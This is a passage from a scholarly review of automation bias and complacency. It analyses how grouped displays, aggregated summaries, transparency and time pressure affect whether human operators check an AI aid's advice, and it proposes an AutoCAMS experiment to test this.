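If participants in the face-matching task could reopen both photographs with a single click, they would probably look again more often than if each photograph needed its own click. But the log would not show whether they had looked at one face or both. Similarly, a grouped display, which shows several related values in one access, lets an operator check a diagnosis with less effort but makes it harder to tell from the click record which values the operator looked at.

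### Grouped displays and the cost of a check

In the earlier example, the aid is wrong one time in ten, and checking all four readings saves an expected 10 points. Under time pressure, each reading uses 3 points, so the full check uses 12 and the operator does better to skip it. If a designer puts the four values on two panels, and opening a panel also uses 3 points, the full check uses only 6 points and becomes worthwhile again.

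The new layout lowers the minimum error rate at which the full check is worthwhile from 12 to 6 percent. An operator who skips the check is therefore making a reasonable choice with the old layout but is complacent with the new one, even though the aid and the time pressure are the same. The operator fails to meet the norm of necessary parameters with either layout, because the four values are necessary however they are arranged.

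It is generous to assume that a panel uses no more time than a single reading, since the operator has to read two values on it. Let *a* be the cost of opening a display, *b* the cost of reading one value, *m* the number of accesses and *n* the number of values. A full check is then worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *m* × *a* + *n* × *b*.

If opening a display uses 2 of the 3 points and reading it uses 1, the two panels reduce the points needed for the check from 12 to 8. If opening uses only 0.5 points and reading uses 2.5, they reduce the total only to 11, and the operator should still skip the check. Grouping helps most when operators spend their time finding and opening displays, as in AutoCAMS, and least when the values are hard to interpret.

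Which values share a panel also matters. In the example of the blocked oxygen valve, where each reading ruled out one rival fault, checking the tank level saved an expected 6 points, the valve setting 2.5, the flow rate 1 and the oxygen graph 0.5. The table assumes that accessing a panel uses 3 points, however many values the panel shows.

| Layout | Accesses worth making | Values displayed | Expected gain after costs |
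|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate readings | tank level | 1 of 4 | 3 |
| Tank level with valve setting, flow rate with graph | first panel | 2 of 4 | 5.5 |
| Tank level with graph, valve setting with flow rate | both panels | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| All four values on one panel | the panel | 4 of 4 | 7 |

With two panels, operators do best if the two most useful readings are on the same panel, because they can then ignore the other one. Splitting those readings gives sensible operators a reason to open both panels. This raises their verification scores but lowers their gain, so a manager who compared the two designs by verification score would choose the worse one.

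### What a click on a panel can show

When each reading has its own click, the verification score counts the values an operator opened. When one click opens a panel of several values, the score is only an upper limit on how many the operator looked at. An operator who opens both panels but reads one value on each scores 100 percent after seeing half of the necessary parameters. Average scores could therefore rise after a redesign even if operators read no more values than before.

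Grouping can also change *r*, the probability that a complete check exposes a wrong diagnosis. In AutoCAMS, operators often have to compare a flow rate with a tank level, and each reading disappears after ten seconds. If both values are on one panel, the operator doesn't have to remember either. But one odd value may be easier to miss among many others. In the example, the 6-point check is worthwhile only if *r* is above 0.6, so a crowded panel could cancel the benefit of easier access.

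An eye tracker could show which values an operator looked at. A researcher could also cover each value on the panel until the operator pointed at it, much as Rieger and colleagues covered the luggage images. But each value would then take more effort to see, which would partly undo the effect of grouping them.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a grouped display for a control room. One screen shows the AI's diagnosis, the plant systems that contributed most to it, and the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically. It also shows a true/false table of the conditions for starting the matching abnormal operating procedure (the plant's written instructions for that kind of disturbance). When the operator selects an item, a shared panel shows the relevant variables and their current values.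 The operator can also open a graph of each variable and see rival diagnoses with the AI's confidence in each.

The confidence figures and the remaining time could help an operator judge whether a further check is worthwhile, if the figures are accurate. But the operator could confirm a diagnosis by reading the word "true" in the table without looking at a value. AI models generate or support each kind of diagnostic information on the screen, so the diagnosis and the evidence for it could be wrong together. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators.

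### Summaries in a recruitment dashboard

Grouping puts values next to each other, whereas aggregation replaces them with a summary. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of aggregation on 93 people, mostly students, who acted as recruiters. Participants used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job.

The first level of the dashboard listed the applicants with an assessment of each. Clicking on an applicant opened a second level with information about education, work experience and personality, and further pages of detail. A third level contained the applicant's conversation with a chatbot. For each job, the researchers planted three errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could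 find these errors only on the second level.

Some participants saw a single matching percentage for each applicant on the first level, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The researchers combined each display with three kinds of prior information. Everyone read a general description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. Another group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards.

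Kupfer and colleagues measured checking by the time spent, clicks made and pages visited on each level. The warning about errors had some effect. For the first job, the warned group visited an average of 15.2 pages of detail, compared with 8.3 for the group given only general information. For the second job, the difference was similar but not significant, and the significant differences were on the third level, where there were no errors to find.

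Four of the 18 comparisons between these groups were significant, and three of those concerned the same visits to the chatbot conversations. Kupfer and colleagues report a tendency towards more checking on every indicator. But for the first job, the warned group spent 121 seconds on the applicants' main pages, compared with 234 seconds for the group given general information. The groups did not differ significantly in the overall test of time for that job.

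The Berlin training experiments could not show what a warning does by itself. This experiment suggests that a warning can make people open more pages, at least for a short time. The warning did not make them choose better applicants. The warned group chose 4.39 suitable applicants out of five for each job, compared with 4.10 and 4.46 in the group with general information.

This is surprising because participants who opened more detail pages generally chose better (*r* = 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second). Perhaps careful people both open more pages and judge applicants well, in which case persuading someone to open another page might not help. There was also little room to improve, because every group averaged more than four out of five. The researchers excluded four people who finished both tasks unusually fast, which may have removed the clearest cases of complacency.

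The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly. These ratings partly measure how thorough participants thought they had been, because two of the four questions asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked.

Information about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or decision quality. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder may add little.

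Participants who saw a single percentage spent less time on the first level than those who saw three ratings (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job, and 63 compared with 106 for the second). Aggregation made no significant difference to any other measure of checking, or to the quality of decisions. Three ratings take longer to read than one percentage, and participants could not detect errors from the first level, however long they spent on it. The abstract's recommendation to show less aggregated data to reduce automation bias therefore goes further than the results support.

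The cost norm gives no strong reason to expect more checking on the second level either. In both versions, participants had to open an applicant's page to find a missing requirement, so checking took the same effort. The experiment did not include a grouped display, which would have shown each applicant's essential qualifications next to the assessment.

### When people look up an alternative

Checking can take much more work than opening a page. In Müller and Pohl's *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions* (2024), 25 people played engineers who needed a part to turn chocolate bars over in a wrapping machine. A simulated decision support system offered them an existing part to adapt and a new one to exchange it for. To evaluate either part, they had to work through four screens, compare the two versions on each screen against four requirements, and keep track of the totals.

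Each participant solved 30 problems. They could see at the start whether the new part would be ready in time, but they had to work through the screens to find out whether the existing part met the requirements. The table shows how often they finished checking the new part.

| Existing part | New part ready in time | New part too late |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every requirement | 37% | 8% |
| Falls short on one property, but the totals are acceptable | 58% | 17% |
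| Breaks the limit for a total | 88% | not included |

Participants mostly looked for an alternative when they had a reason to need one. When the 14 who usually began with the existing part found that it met every requirement, they went on to check the new part in only 12 percent of the problems where it would be ready in time and 10 percent of those where it would not. Participants also settled for the new part in this way, and 68 percent of all participants chose it at least once without fully checking the existing one.

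It is hard to say whether participants checked too little. The unchecked part could have earned a higher score, and Müller and Pohl designed half of the problems so that the new part did. However, participants had to decide for themselves whether a few more points justified weeks of imaginary construction work. Without an agreed value for the points, the cost norm cannot determine how much checking was enough.

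Müller and Pohl did not vary how hard the information was to access, so their experiment cannot show how much this affected checking. They suggest that checking was unusually demanding because participants had to do mental arithmetic and remember the first part's score while they worked through the second. In earlier studies, people checked thoroughly even when this was slow and tedious, but those checks took less thought. Müller and Pohl also cite research in which people used shortcuts when they had to gather information piece by piece, but not when they could see it all at once. This is a good reason to expect a side-by-side display to increase checking.

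A better layout might not be enough, though. When the existing part broke a limit, participants finished checking the new part in 88 percent of the problems but chose it in only 72 percent. In the other 16 percent, they had checked an acceptable part and still chose one that failed, even though the summary screen showed the failing part's totals next to the limits.

### Reasons for the aid's advice

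Designers can also make an aid more transparent, meaning that its display gives users more information about how it reached its advice. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, studied whether this helps people who have little time. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice, and had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision.

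The shorter time limit made participants use the aid less accurately and raised their perceived workload. Greater transparency made their use of the aid more accurate, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. In an invented example, transparency might raise accuracy from 80 to 85 percent with a 25-second limit and from 70 to 75 percent with a 12-second limit. Transparency would help under both limits, but accuracy would still be ten points lower under the shorter one.

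*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* used a similar task and measured checking as well as decisions. Participants could verify the aid's advice with a calculator, but lost money if they did. When more money depended on a decision, they verified more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, as the cost norm recommends. They verified less often when the aid was more transparent, and their decisions were no more accurate.

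If their decisions were also no less accurate, they were right to avoid the penalty. They may have checked by reading the reasons on the screen instead of using the calculator. A researcher who counted only uses of the calculator would then mistake this change of method for complacency.

*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) reports a less favourable result. Ninety people solved 19 route-planning problems online. Each map showed an initial route, an alternative that a simulated AI recommended, and a warning label where there was a disruption. The recommendation was right in the 15 problems where the disruption was on the initial route and wrong in the four where it was not. The system also showed some participants the cause of the disruption, such as snow or an accident, and the reason for changing course, such as avoiding a traffic jam.

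Participants who received these explanations followed wrong recommendations about 25 percentage points more often. The median participant followed two of the four wrong recommendations, compared with one without explanations. Participants with explanations also followed slightly fewer of the right recommendations, so the explanations had made them worse at telling good advice from bad, not simply more willing to agree.

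If the two groups were about equal in size, participants without explanations made roughly 15 correct decisions out of 19, and those with explanations made about 13. Someone who accepted every recommendation would also have made 15. The explanations therefore made decisions less accurate in this task, but even without them participants gained nothing overall by using their own judgement.

The experiment measured complacency by how often participants followed wrong recommendations, and did not record whether they had looked at the disruption on the map. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* suggests that they may have looked less carefully because the explanation sounded convincing, or that its details may have drawn their attention away from the map, but it has no measure that could distinguish these possibilities. Participants had no time limit but were told to decide as quickly as possible.

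The problem did not show up in participants' attitudes, which were measured with a questionnaire adapted from Merritt and colleagues. The group with explanations scored lower for complacency, mainly because its members were less inclined to hand work over to an AI. Across all participants, neither part of the questionnaire correlated with how often people followed wrong recommendations.

### Why transparency can help in one task and harm in another

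These results are compatible if some explanations helped people check the advice more than others did. Suppose AFIRA diagnoses a blocked oxygen valve and adds that the valve is open but nothing is flowing through it. The operator now has two of the necessary parameters without opening a display. If AFIRA instead adds that dust probably caused the blockage, the operator has more to read and no better way to tell a blocked valve from an empty tank.

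The route explanations were more like the remark about dust. The cause of a disruption does not show whether it is on the route, so a participant could read about an accident whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In the vehicle task, transparency probably gave participants more information to compare with the needs of the mission. Tatasciore et al. (2024) added the reasoning behind the advice and also found that people used the aid more accurately and made correct decisions faster. However, there was no gain in accuracy in the experiment with the calculator, so the type of task alone does not determine whether transparency helps.

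The findings also differ because the experiments used different measures. Suppose an aid is right 80 percent of the time. Without an explanation, people accept 80 percent of its right advice and 30 percent of its wrong advice. With an explanation, they accept 95 percent of the right advice and 50 percent of the wrong advice, and their overall accuracy rises from 78 to 86 percent. A researcher who measured accuracy would report an improvement, while one who counted only accepted wrong advice would report more complacency. The choice of measure cannot explain the whole difference in findings, because explanations in the route task also made people follow less of the right advice.

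### Crossing time pressure with grouped displays

No published experiment appears to have varied both time pressure and the grouping of information while scoring checking against a normative model. Tatasciore and Loft varied the time limit and the amount of information about the aid's reasoning, and Kupfer and colleagues varied aggregation under a single ten-minute limit. Neither compared people who opened values separately with people who could open them in groups.

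An experimenter could adapt AutoCAMS for this purpose. One group would open four necessary values separately and another would open them on two panels. Everyone would also earn points in a second task, but only while no reading was open. If an access took three seconds and the second task paid one point per second, each access would use 3 points. The experimenter could increase the time pressure by raising the rate of pay. With an aid that is wrong one time in ten, a loss of 100 points for a wrong repair, and faults that only all four values together can expose, the cost norm would give these answers:

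| Points lost per access | Four separate readings | Two panels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | check (uses 8, saves 10) | check (uses 4, saves 10) |
| 3 | accept unchecked (uses 12, saves 10) | check (uses 6, saves 10) |
| 6 | accept unchecked (uses 24, saves 10) | accept unchecked (uses 12, saves 10) |

Participants who follow the norm should stop checking when an access uses more than 2.5 points with separate readings, or more than 5 with panels. Participants with panels who stopped at 2.5 points would be checking too little, while those with separate readings who continued up to 5 would be checking too much. Participants would need to know the aid's error rate and the size of the loss, or they might stop at the wrong point because they had misjudged the aid.

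The researcher should calculate the verification score for correct diagnoses only, and use an eye tracker to count the values participants looked at on each panel. At the end, the aid would give one false diagnosis, and the researcher would ask them what they had read, as Manzey and colleagues did.

That last part would need many more people than most of the AutoCAMS experiments had. A researcher would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in commission errors from 40 to 20 percent between the two layouts. Testing whether the benefit of panels changes under time pressure would take considerably more people.
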